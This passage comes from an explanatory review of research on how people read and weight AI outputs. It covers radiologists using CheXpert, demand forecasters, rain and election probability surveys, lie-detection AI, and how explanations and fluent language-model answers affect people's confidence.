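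Before starting, participants learned how the model worked, that it used only the X-ray, and how it had performed against other radiologists. They saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, 16% thought the model was inaccurate. Few participants can therefore have mistaken a probability for a rank or supposed that the model used the notes. But 50 examples are too few to learn what the model usually outputs for an X-ray like the one on the screen, which a person needs to know to allow for overlap.

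### An accurate model that did not help

CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions. But the radiologists' estimates did add information, because a statistical formula that combined a radiologist's own estimate with the model's reached an AUC of 0.88.

When the radiologists could see the model's predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the model's, but their average error did not fall significantly. Error was the gap between a radiologist's probability and the verdict of a panel of experts. Seeing the clinical history cut it by 4.0%. Radiologists spent about 2.8 minutes on each patient, and about 4% longer with the model.

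The average effect is small because gains in some cases nearly cancel losses in others. Seeing the model's prediction reduced radiologists' error when the model gave a finding a probability below 20%, but when the probability was in the middle of the scale, it increased their error and led to more wrong decisions about treatment. The prediction also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the finding was absent.

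Double counting can explain the harm. It can make a radiologist raise an estimate that the model's output should lower, as with the patient the radiologist put at 70% and the model put at 30%. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when they saw outputs between 20% and 60%, but they would have lowered them if they had combined the evidence correctly.

For a closer test, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how the model's evidence taken alone compared with its correct meaning given what the radiologist knew. They then compared the actual change in error with what three kinds of reasoning would produce. A negative number means that the model helped:

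| The model's evidence, taken alone | Share of assessments | Observed change | Bayes' rule | Underweighting only | Underweighting and double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to +0.002, almost zero. If the radiologists had followed Bayes' rule, the total would have been about −0.077, which would have cut their average error of 0.22 by roughly a third. The model's predictions therefore contained a lot of useful information, but the radiologists lost nearly all of its benefit.

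Of the three kinds of reasoning, only the one with double counting produces harm in the second and third rows. But it accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement in the first row, where underweighting alone comes closer to the observed figure.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) finds that radiologists with the model did slightly better than radiologists alone and worse than the model alone. This held in data from both designs that repeat patients, with and without clinical history. The shortfall against the model was always more than twice its standard error, but the gain over radiologists alone was more than twice its standard error only when they had no clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the model, and few to both.

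People and AI can do better together than either does alone. On a coding benchmark cited in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, people working with an AI agent passed 31.11% of the tasks, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the agent alone. We can't tell from these overall rates which tasks gained from the combination. The agent was also far weaker than the people, whereas CheXpert was better than most of the radiologists.

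### How much weight the radiologists gave the model

To estimate b and d, Agarwal and colleagues first had to work out what each radiologist should have concluded. They trained a program to predict the expert verdict from the model's outputs and the probabilities the radiologist had given without the model, and they treated its prediction as the correct estimate. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may give two different probabilities, and this noise would distort the weight on the radiologist's own estimate. They corrected for it using other radiologists' readings of the same patient.

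They then fitted three versions of the formula, which differ in how far the radiologist allows for overlap:

| What the radiologist allows for | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap with their own view of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlap with their own view of all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The misfit figure measures how far the data depart from what each version implies. The version with no allowance for overlap fits far better than the other two, and formal tests reject both in its favour. This is the main evidence for signal dependence neglect. The evidence for automation neglect is stronger, because b is well below d in all three versions. The size of automation neglect is less certain, because b doubles if we assume radiologists allow for all the overlap.

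Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of being sued might explain the results, but the data do not fit this account. A radiologist who worries about missing a disease might raise an estimate when the model's is higher but refuse to lower it when the model's is lower. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the model gave a finding a very low probability, and those were the cases in which it helped them.

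A single pair of weights still simplifies what people do. Kovach and colleagues found much the same pattern in the radiologists' reports as among their own participants. A confident prediction moved people more when it contradicted a view they were nearly sure of, and less when their own estimate was in the middle of the scale. Radiologists also differ from one another, so a value of 0.26 describes the group better than it describes any one radiologist.

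People can underweight a model because they underrate its accuracy or because they overrate their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which fact-checkers saw a model's probability that a statement was true. When the model was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the model would have done alone, and some overrode it even when it was 95% confident. This was mainly because they overrated their own information. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring contrasted them with the radiologists, who underweighted the model almost entirely because they thought it was less accurate than it was. Moehring attributes the difference to radiologists having read so many X-rays that they know how reliable their own judgement is. If so, fact-checkers need to see a record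 of their own errors, while radiologists need to see the model's.

### How firm the radiology results are

All these errors are measured against expert opinion. Five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York gave a probability for each finding, and Agarwal and colleagues counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%. They had no better standard, because most of these conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect of having the condition. If all five experts made the same mistake, the study would count a participant who got the patient right as wrong.

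The five experts also saw the clinical history. This probably makes the history look more valuable and the model less valuable, because participants who read the same notes as the experts are more likely to agree with them. The results held when Agarwal and colleagues used a lower cut-off of 30%, kept only cases where the panel was clear, or replaced the panel with the other participants, but these checks can't detect mistakes that radiologists share.

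Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment and its two main findings in advance, but not the comparison of the three versions of the formula, so they could have chosen the method of comparison after seeing the data. When they repeated the analysis with every finding for which the model gave a prediction, the version with no allowance for overlap again fitted best, which makes a lucky choice less likely.

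The classifier's age is harder to allow for. A newer model might give fewer of the uncertain predictions that did the harm, and one that could read the notes would have some of the information that only the radiologists had. Either change would alter the balance of gains and losses, even if radiologists reasoned the same way.

### Which radiologists gain

Although the average effect was close to zero, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the model. A hospital that could identify them beforehand might give the predictions only to them. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of 140 of the radiologists, Feiyang Yu and colleagues looked for a way to predict who would benefit, but found that a radiologist's performance without the model was not a consistent predictor. Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior author of the study, argued in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*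 that developers should tailor such tools to the individual, but the study did not establish which characteristics of a radiologist they should use to do so.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin used all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Average accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% with the model. These figures are much higher than the 73% of correct decisions in Agarwal and colleagues' paper because the two papers define "correct" differently. Martin counts a diagnosis as correct if the radiologist's probability is on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Agarwal and colleagues count recommendations for treatment or follow-up, which radiologists often make even for a finding they think is unlikely. The radiologists' choices implied that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, so someone with those priorities would act once the probability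 passes one third.

Measuring which radiologists improve with the model is easy to get wrong, because a radiologist who has a bad day without it will look both unskilled and much improved by it. Martin avoided this by estimating each radiologist's skill from every patient except the one on whom the radiologist's improvement was being measured.

Accuracy alone only weakly predicted who gained from the model, as Yu and colleagues had found. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 percentage points less, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the difference grew to 0.69 points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. These two effects partly offset each other, because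 accurate radiologists have less room to improve but also tend to know better when they need help.

The result for confidence is fragile. Among the 33 radiologists who read every patient in all four conditions, the association was only 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from chance. It was also no longer significant when Martin used a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy in ten bands. The result for accuracy held up in both checks. Even so, a hospital that gave out predictions on this basis would be relying on differences of less than one percentage point.

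### Clinical history beside the model's output

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that radiologists make less use of facts the model lacks when they can see its predictions. Without the predictions, clinical history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed benchmark, most of all in the cases where it should have helped most. Radiologists who had both the history and the predictions moved further from the benchmark in those cases.

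Some loss is reasonable, because a person who learns more from the image has less left to learn from the patient's history. Suppose general knowledge, the radiologist's reading of the image and the history are independent and each have a precision of 1. Without the model, the history reduces the expected squared error from 1/2 to 1/3, a gain of 0.167. If the model doubles the precision of what the radiologist gets from the image, the history reduces the error from 1/3 to 1/4, a gain of 0.083, which is half as large even though the radiologist has made no mistake.

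According to the working paper, the actual loss was about 2.6 times the reasonable one, which would be 0.217 in the example. The history was worth only 0.167, so a radiologist who lost that much would do worse with the history than without it, much as in the reversal above.

The radiologists remained active on the screen, but they engaged less with the patient's history and kept their estimates closer to the model's. The same loss appeared in clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled. For this reason, the working paper suggests that simple rules for deciding who should see the predictions are unlikely to work well.

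INSEAD's summary of the working paper does not name the dataset, but the set-up matches the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. The working paper is therefore probably a new analysis of the same radiologists, so it can't safely be counted as independent confirmation.

If so, it has to fit with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that, on average, the history helped about as much with the model as without it. The two results can both be true because the notes that accompany an X-ray range from a useful account of the illness to a single symptom or nothing at all, and an average over all of them can hide a loss in the few cases where the notes matter a great deal. The figures in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* also point toward a loss, since the model helped radiologists less when they had the history, but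 the differences were only about as large as their standard errors.

Independent data confirm that the value of clinical history varies by disease. *CheXthought* (2026) collects written reasoning about chest X-rays from radiologists and trainees. When clinical context was available, they mentioned it in 54.9% of their explanations. Explanations that mentioned it were accurate 29.4% of the time, against 24.9% for the rest, though for some diseases the difference was reversed. The advantage of mentioning context was largest for collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts and lung opacity. The doctor who orders the X-ray often names or strongly hints at these diagnoses, so the "local knowledge" may be little more than a colleague's guess. Participants also chose when to mention the context, so the comparison can't show that reading it made them more accurate.

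### A constant weight on the algorithm

Staying too close to a model when one's own information matters most is also what Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, expected people to do in a very different task. They call the habit naive advice weighting. A person makes a forecast, looks at the algorithm's forecast and settles on a point between the two:

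final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

The weight w stays about the same from case to case, whether or not the person knows something that the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose a shop's algorithm uses past sales to forecast that the shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and this is the best estimate those sales allow. The manager looks at the same sales and guesses 140. If the manager gives the two numbers equal weight, the final forecast is 120. The manager had no information that the algorithm lacked, so the forecast should have stayed at 100.

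The next week, the manager knows that a street festival will sell another 80 umbrellas. The algorithm again gives 100. The manager adds the 80 to the earlier guess of 140 to get 220, and the final forecast is 160, halfway between 100 and 220. The right answer is 180, the algorithm's 100 plus 80 for the festival. The manager has moved too far from the algorithm in the ordinary week and not far enough in the festival week. No single weight fixes both errors, because the right weight on the manager's guess is zero in the ordinary week and two thirds in the festival week.

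A fixed weighted average can be the best way to combine two forecasts if they are independent estimates of the same quantity and the reliability of each stays the same from case to case. It fails here because the manager's forecast mixes new information with a poorer reading of sales figures that the algorithm has already used. Only the new information should change the algorithm's forecast, but a single weight applies to both.

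Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended toward a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced error by 25%, because people became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast, which reduced error by 34%.

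An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, gives a theoretical reason why this should work. It compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they alone know, and proves that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement includes random error. In the festival week, the manager's misreading of past sales affects a complete forecast of 220 but not an adjustment of 80.

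The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that CheXpert used only the X-ray, the kind of information that helped people in the second forecasting experiment. They still behaved as if the model's evidence were separate from their own. One likely reason is that radiologists have more trouble separating what they know from what the model used. A shop manager can easily tell a festival from a sales record, and a radiologist can set the notes apart in the same way, but most of what a radiologist knows comes from the X-ray itself. Knowing that the model used the same image does not tell radiologists how much of their own impression its output already contains. The information may still have helped them somewhat, but the experiment had no comparison group without it to test this.

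Giving the model the same weight in every case could also explain why radiologists neglect it on average yet follow it too closely when the patient's history matters most. That weight can be too low for most cases but too high when the notes should count for more than the image. Nobody has tested this explanation on the radiologists.

### What changes outside the experiment

In the radiology experiment, the researchers gathered the local knowledge and put it on the screen. In a hospital, the decisive fact may be in a phone call or an old file, and the radiologist has to realize it is worth looking for. If a prediction makes radiologists pay less attention to notes in front of them, it may also make them less likely to search for notes they haven't been given. An experiment that supplies the notes can't measure that effect. The experiment also left out comparisons with earlier X-rays, one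 of the most useful kinds of local knowledge, because every case was a patient's first encounter.

The participants seem to have taken the task seriously. Their diagnoses were about as good as those of the Stanford radiologists who had originally treated the same cases, and the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and nobody could sue them. In practice, radiologists leave a record when they override a model or make a mistake by following it. Either possibility might change how much weight they give the model.

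More experience with the model could also change the result. Each radiologist made between 60 and 240 readings. Someone who worked with the same model for years and learned how the patients fared might discover which X-rays it gets wrong, or might stop checking it. Agarwal and colleagues say that studying the effects of training or experience would take longer studies or different designs. The forecasting experiments have a similar limitation, because people who predict demand online for 20 unfamiliar products have not spent years learning which of their hunches to trust.

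The method is also hard to extend to systems that write text. When a model gives a probability of pneumonia, researchers can calculate what a perfect reasoner would have concluded and measure how far a radiologist falls short. Moehring told Krass that generative AI offers no such natural benchmark, which makes it harder to tell whether people are using it well.

Hospital records, such as those on software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, cover several years of daily work. But researchers using them can't ask a doctor to judge the same case twice, two weeks apart, once with the prediction and once without, so they have to infer what the doctor would have decided without it.

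## Surveys and experiments on how people read scores, probabilities and explanations

Before the radiologists judged any X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues explained the model's figures to them and tested their understanding. People who read a weather forecast or ask a chatbot a question rarely get this training. Some researchers have asked these people what they think an output means, and others have observed how they use it.

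### A 30% chance of rain

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. Respondents chose whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. In New York, about two-thirds correctly chose 30% of days. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was 30% of the time.

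When asked which reading was the least appropriate, the Europeans also picked the correct one more often than either of the others. One person in Milan called the correct reading, a percentage of days, "most absurd". People who take the percentage to refer to time or region are sure that it will rain, and wonder only for how long or where. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

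People seem to learn little about what rain probabilities mean from seeing them for years. Mass media had reported them in New York since 1965, in Amsterdam since 1975 and in Berlin since the late 1980s. In Milan they appeared only on the internet, and in Athens the mass media did not report them at all. Apart from New York, the cities with longer exposure did no better at interpreting them. People who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were more often right, but the correlation was only 0.2.

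Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 10–30% chance of rain as rain "almost nowhere" and a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which describes how much of an area gets rain rather than how likely rain is. A Dutch meteorologist told Gigerenzer's team that even some colleagues were confused.

The misreading had little effect on what people said they would do. Respondents stated how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% among those who took the percentage to refer to days, 53.5% among those who took it to refer to time, and 50.6% among those who took it to refer to region. But getting wet on an errand is a small loss, whereas a farmer who thinks a 20% chance of rain means it will certainly rain might put off a harvest and lose part of the crop.

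Later surveys found the same confusion. *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2016) found it among most of its 1,337 participants in Britain and the United States. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig) reports a 2017 survey of a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% chose the correct answer, the share of days, while 47% chose the share of the area. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% answered correctly and 21% chose the area.

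The wording of the survey question may be part of the problem, because its correct answer, "rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow", is an odd phrase. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, a 2018 paper, 92 Americans rated it harder to understand and to picture than any of the wrong answers, and those who found it harder also thought it less correct. The researchers then gave 114 other people a different correct answer, that rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". The ensemble is the set of computer simulations that forecasters run. Of those who chose a listed answer, 67% chose correctly, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the phrase about days.

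Some of that improvement may not be real. In a pilot test for the same paper, 29% of people thought the new phrase referred to forecasters' opinions, but the main study did not list that misreading as a separate answer. People who believed that 30% of forecasters expected rain could therefore have picked the correct answer for the wrong reason. On a second question, however, 73% recognized that it might not rain at all, which matters most for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella or harvest a crop.

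A single multiple-choice question is a rough measure of understanding. *Not as gloomy as we thought* describes an American survey that asked people about the same forecast twice, with slightly different answer choices. In one version 29% of people answered correctly, in the other 19% did, and only 7% got both right.

### How often an alarm comes true

Most weather forecasts give no probability. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn points out that a forecast high of 53 degrees is the middle of a range, perhaps from 49 to 56. A reader who sees a single number, or the words "thunderstorm tomorrow", has to guess how uncertain the forecast is.

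Fleischhut and colleagues asked respondents to imagine ten summer days on which the forecast announced a thunderstorm in their area for the next afternoon, and to estimate how many of those storms would occur. In Germany, about two in ten such storms do. The median answer was six from the public and five from the weather service's experts. Only 13% of the public and 28% of the experts came within one storm of the right answer.

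A doctor with a flagged patient also needs to know what share of alarms are true. Weather services accept many false alarms for thunderstorms to miss few storms, but they don't state this choice in the forecast. People were more accurate about missed storms. About four in ten thunderstorms arrive without a forecast the day before, and the median answer in both groups was three in ten.

Some wrong answers don't reflect a firm belief. Many respondents said "five out of ten", which some people use to mean that they have no idea. Fleischhut and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the public used it this way on the question about false alarms.

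### Win probabilities and vote shares

Election forecasts can give a candidate's expected share of the vote or probability of winning, and the two numbers can look very different. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). A candidate stands at 52% in the polls with a standard error of two percentage points, so a tie is one standard error away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. This race would traditionally have been reported as a statistical dead heat.

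The probability also depends heavily on how large an error the forecaster assumes. The real error of polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters publish. If the standard error in Gelman's example is four points instead of two, the chance of winning drops from 84% to 69%, although the candidate's expected share is still 52%.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran an experiment with 4,151 Americans to test how people read election forecasts given as win probabilities or vote shares. A win probability made people more certain that the leading candidate would win than a vote share did. Roughly one in ten mistook the probability for a share of the vote, reading an 85% chance of winning as 85% of the votes. People who saw a vote share did not mistake it for a chance of winning.

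Such a mistake could keep people at home. In a standard model of voting, a person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. Someone who expects a landslide thinks that P is close to zero. Westwood and colleagues had people play a game that simulated elections, in which voting had a cost. They voted less often as the win probability moved away from 50%, whereas vote shares had no detectable effect.

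The forecaster Nate Silver argued that the paper should not have been published, because participants who saw probabilities were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could not find evidence of this underconfidence in the paper. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested how both Silver and the paper could be right. A person who hears "75%" may give a lower figure when asked for the chance of winning, but still expect a landslide. That person would look underconfident in a study that asked for probabilities and overconfident in one that asked for margins.

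Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen separately ran experiments that Gelman compares with those of Westwood and colleagues. In one, with 1,163 participants, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 guessed that the forecast gave her 60.5% of the vote, when it actually gave her 52.6%. People who saw the vote share underestimated her chance of winning, so forecasters who replace the probability with a vote share introduce a different error.

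It is much less certain that the misreading changes elections. Neither team found a significant effect on people's stated intention to vote. Westwood's team replied that 93% of their respondents had said they would vote, which left little room for a difference, and that saying so takes less effort than voting. That leaves the game as their main experimental evidence on turnout. Urminsky added that people misjudge close races only slightly, and that in lopsided races, where they misjudge more, a great many people would have to stay home to change the result.

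### Agreement is not understanding

In the rain and election surveys, people say what a forecast means, and researchers compare their answers with a correct one. Most experiments with AI instead record whether people end up with the AI's answer. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) describes two common measures. The agreement percentage is how often a person's final answer matches the model's, and the switching percentage is how often people adopt the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Researchers often treat both as measures of trust, but people may switch without trusting the model, because they don't know the answer, or agree because they already knew it.

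People can agree with a model much of the time without being influenced by it. In Papantonis and Belle's task, people judged whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time, and in a pilot test people alone were right 65.6% of the time. If people and the model made their errors independently, both would be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time even if nobody saw the model's answer.

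Papantonis and Belle found that showing people the model's confidence was enough to improve their accuracy. Explanations improved their understanding of the model, both by their own account and on objective questions, a benefit that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

Two older experiments with COMPAS scores show how hard it is to detect a bias from people's agreement with a score. In the first, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Those who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the COMPAS score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time. A written warning about possible bias against minorities made no significant difference either.

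In the second experiment, the researchers showed one group scores three points above the real ones and the other group scores three points below, within the limits of the scale. The group with the raised scores gave the defendants an average risk rating of 5.96, while the other group gave the same defendants 3.88. The researchers concluded that the scores had acted as anchors.

The scores clearly influenced people, but that alone doesn't show bias. In a classic study of anchoring, judges threw rigged dice before they sentenced a shoplifter. Those who threw a high number gave eight months on average, and those who threw a low number gave five. Dice contain no information about the crime, so any influence is an error. But a risk score does contain information, and as far as the participants could tell, the altered scores were genuine. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would also have given higher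 ratings after higher scores. To show that people overreacted, the researchers would have needed to know how much the scores should have changed their ratings.

The participants may also have misread the scores. Beside each profile, they saw a statement that COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime within two years, followed by a number and a risk level. They were not told that the number is a rank. Someone who took an 8 to mean an 80% chance would have been strongly influenced by it even without anchoring.

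### When the AI is sure that someone is lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people followed an AI less closely when it was more confident, the opposite of what they would do if they took its confidence at face value. In the study, 373 people judged whether written statements about events such as surgery or a car accident were true, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Beside each statement was a judgement from an invented AI on the same scale. Some participants were told that the AI was 89% accurate, and others 54%.

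Participants moved an average of about 19 points away from the AI when it called a statement a lie, and about 5 points when it called a statement true. They moved further when the accusation was more confident. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume honesty and hesitate to accuse someone because a false accusation has bad social consequences. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from it.

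But distance from the AI is a poor measure of rejection. Suppose a participant thinks that most statements are probably true and gives each one +20, then looks at the AI's figure and always settles halfway between the two:

| AI's judgement | Participant's final judgement | Distance from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| −5, weak accusation | +7.5, true | 12.5 |
| −45, confident accusation | −12.5, lie | 32.5 |
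| +5, weakly true | +12.5, true | 7.5 |
| +45, confidently true | +32.5, true | 12.5 |

This participant moves furthest from the confident accusation, yet accepts it and rejects the weak one. The distance also grows much more for accusations than for judgements that a statement is true, as it did in the experiment. Someone who gives the AI a fixed weight, as the shop manager did with the umbrella forecast, can therefore produce the result without any special dislike of confident accusations.

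The experiment gives better evidence that people made the accurate AI's judgements worse. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.90, but participants who saw its judgements reached only 0.76. If they had toned down every judgement by the same proportion, the ranking of the statements and the AUC would not have changed. Their own impressions must have changed the order, mostly for the worse. With the 54% accurate AI, participants reached 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

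The confidence figures were also misleading because Loconte and colleagues assigned them at random. A judgement of −45 was no more likely to be right than one of −5, so participants lost no accuracy by ignoring the AI's confidence. The experiment therefore shows how people react to displayed confidence, but not whether they could use calibrated confidence. Participants also received no bonus for accuracy, and nobody was harmed by a false accusation.

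People may react differently to an AI's prediction when they have asked for it. In earlier work that Loconte and colleagues describe, some participants could choose whether to see a lie detector's prediction, while others always saw it. Those who asked for it were more likely to follow a prediction that someone was lying. In many workplaces the prediction appears on the screen automatically, which is closer to what the participants without a choice experienced.

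### Explanations that raise confidence

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's answer before its explanation, to separate the effects of the two. They gave 27 people puzzles in which one panel of a visual pattern was missing. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had mattered most. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

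| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants read on the screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it did as well on these puzzles, they could have gained another 26 percentage points by copying every answer. The odds that participants would adopt an AI answer that contradicted theirs fell by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence.

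After seeing the explanation, people were more confident but no more accurate. The increase in confidence was small, and because every participant saw an explanation at the last step, some of the increase could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

Cohen and colleagues went on to compare different kinds of help in separate groups of 20 people. They chose the problems so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. This lets them separate two things that the agreement percentage mixes together. One is agreement with the AI when it is right, and the other is recovery, meaning that the person rejects a wrong AI answer and finds the right one. Accuracy follows from the two:

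accuracy = 0.6 × agreement when the AI is right + 0.4 × recovery when it is wrong

Someone who copies every answer has 100% agreement, no recovery and an accuracy of 60%. One set of groups solved visual puzzles, and another solved logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools:

| Task and help beyond the AI's answer | Agreement when AI is right | Recovery when AI is wrong | Accuracy |
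|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, none | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and all the groups with an AI did much better. The differences between kinds of help were too small to distinguish from chance. On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations clearly helped, and the group that received them was the only one to beat the AI alone. Judged only by agreement with right answers, the explanations worked almost equally well on both tasks, but recovery was about three times as high on the LSAT questions.

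One possible reason is that readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can check a verbal description of a visual pattern. But the explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, and the newer model's explanations may have been better. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. No group answered the LSAT questions without an AI, so the experiment can't show how much the AI helped overall.

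An explanation that people can follow may still misdescribe how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation seems plausible, whether it helps people with their task, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, but its explanation describes a shadow on the lung. A radiologist who sees the shadow will find the explanation convincing and trust the next prediction more. Ratings of how clear or trustworthy an explanation seems don't measure whether it is faithful.

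### Long and fluent answers

A language model can have a fairly good internal estimate of whether its answer is right and still write every answer in the same confident tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses two gaps to measure how much of that information fails to reach readers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

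Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Internally, it gives an average probability of 80% to its right answers and 30% to its wrong ones, or 60% overall. People who read the answers are 77% confident in the right ones and 72% confident in the wrong ones, or 75% overall. The calibration gap is 15 percentage points. The discrimination gap is probably more harmful here, because people can hardly tell which answers to check. If they lowered their confidence by 15 points on every answer, the calibration gap would disappear, but they still wouldn't know where the errors were.

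Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Length is often a reasonable clue to what a person knows, since someone who knows little about a subject usually has trouble writing a long and detailed answer, but a language model can write at length about anything. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so at least part of the problem was that the original wording did not convey that confidence.

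Fluency, meaning how easy a text feels to read and understand, may mislead people in a similar way. People often take it as a sign that a statement is true. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, respondents judged the correct meaning of a rain forecast to be wrong because its wording was awkward. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so the same habit would lead readers to trust their errors. However, the experiment did not involve language models, and it compared an awkward sentence with clearer ones, while nearly everything a chatbot writes is easy to read.

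### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

People also judge an AI by the kinds of task at which it succeeds or fails. If a person can't do simple sums, we reasonably doubt that they can do calculus. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for applying this reasoning to an AI. The order of difficulty may be different for an AI than for a person.

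Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants, who were rewarded for accuracy, then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on particular problems. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found harder, though they expected a larger drop for a person. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' predictions fell by about 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person.

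Projection also affected what participants learned from examples. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more when they saw it fail a problem that people find easy than when they saw it fail a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. Yet failing an easy problem did not predict worse performance from ChatGPT than failing a hard one. The model is now long out of date, and newer models will fail on different problems, but the experiment tests people's expectations, which may change more slowly.

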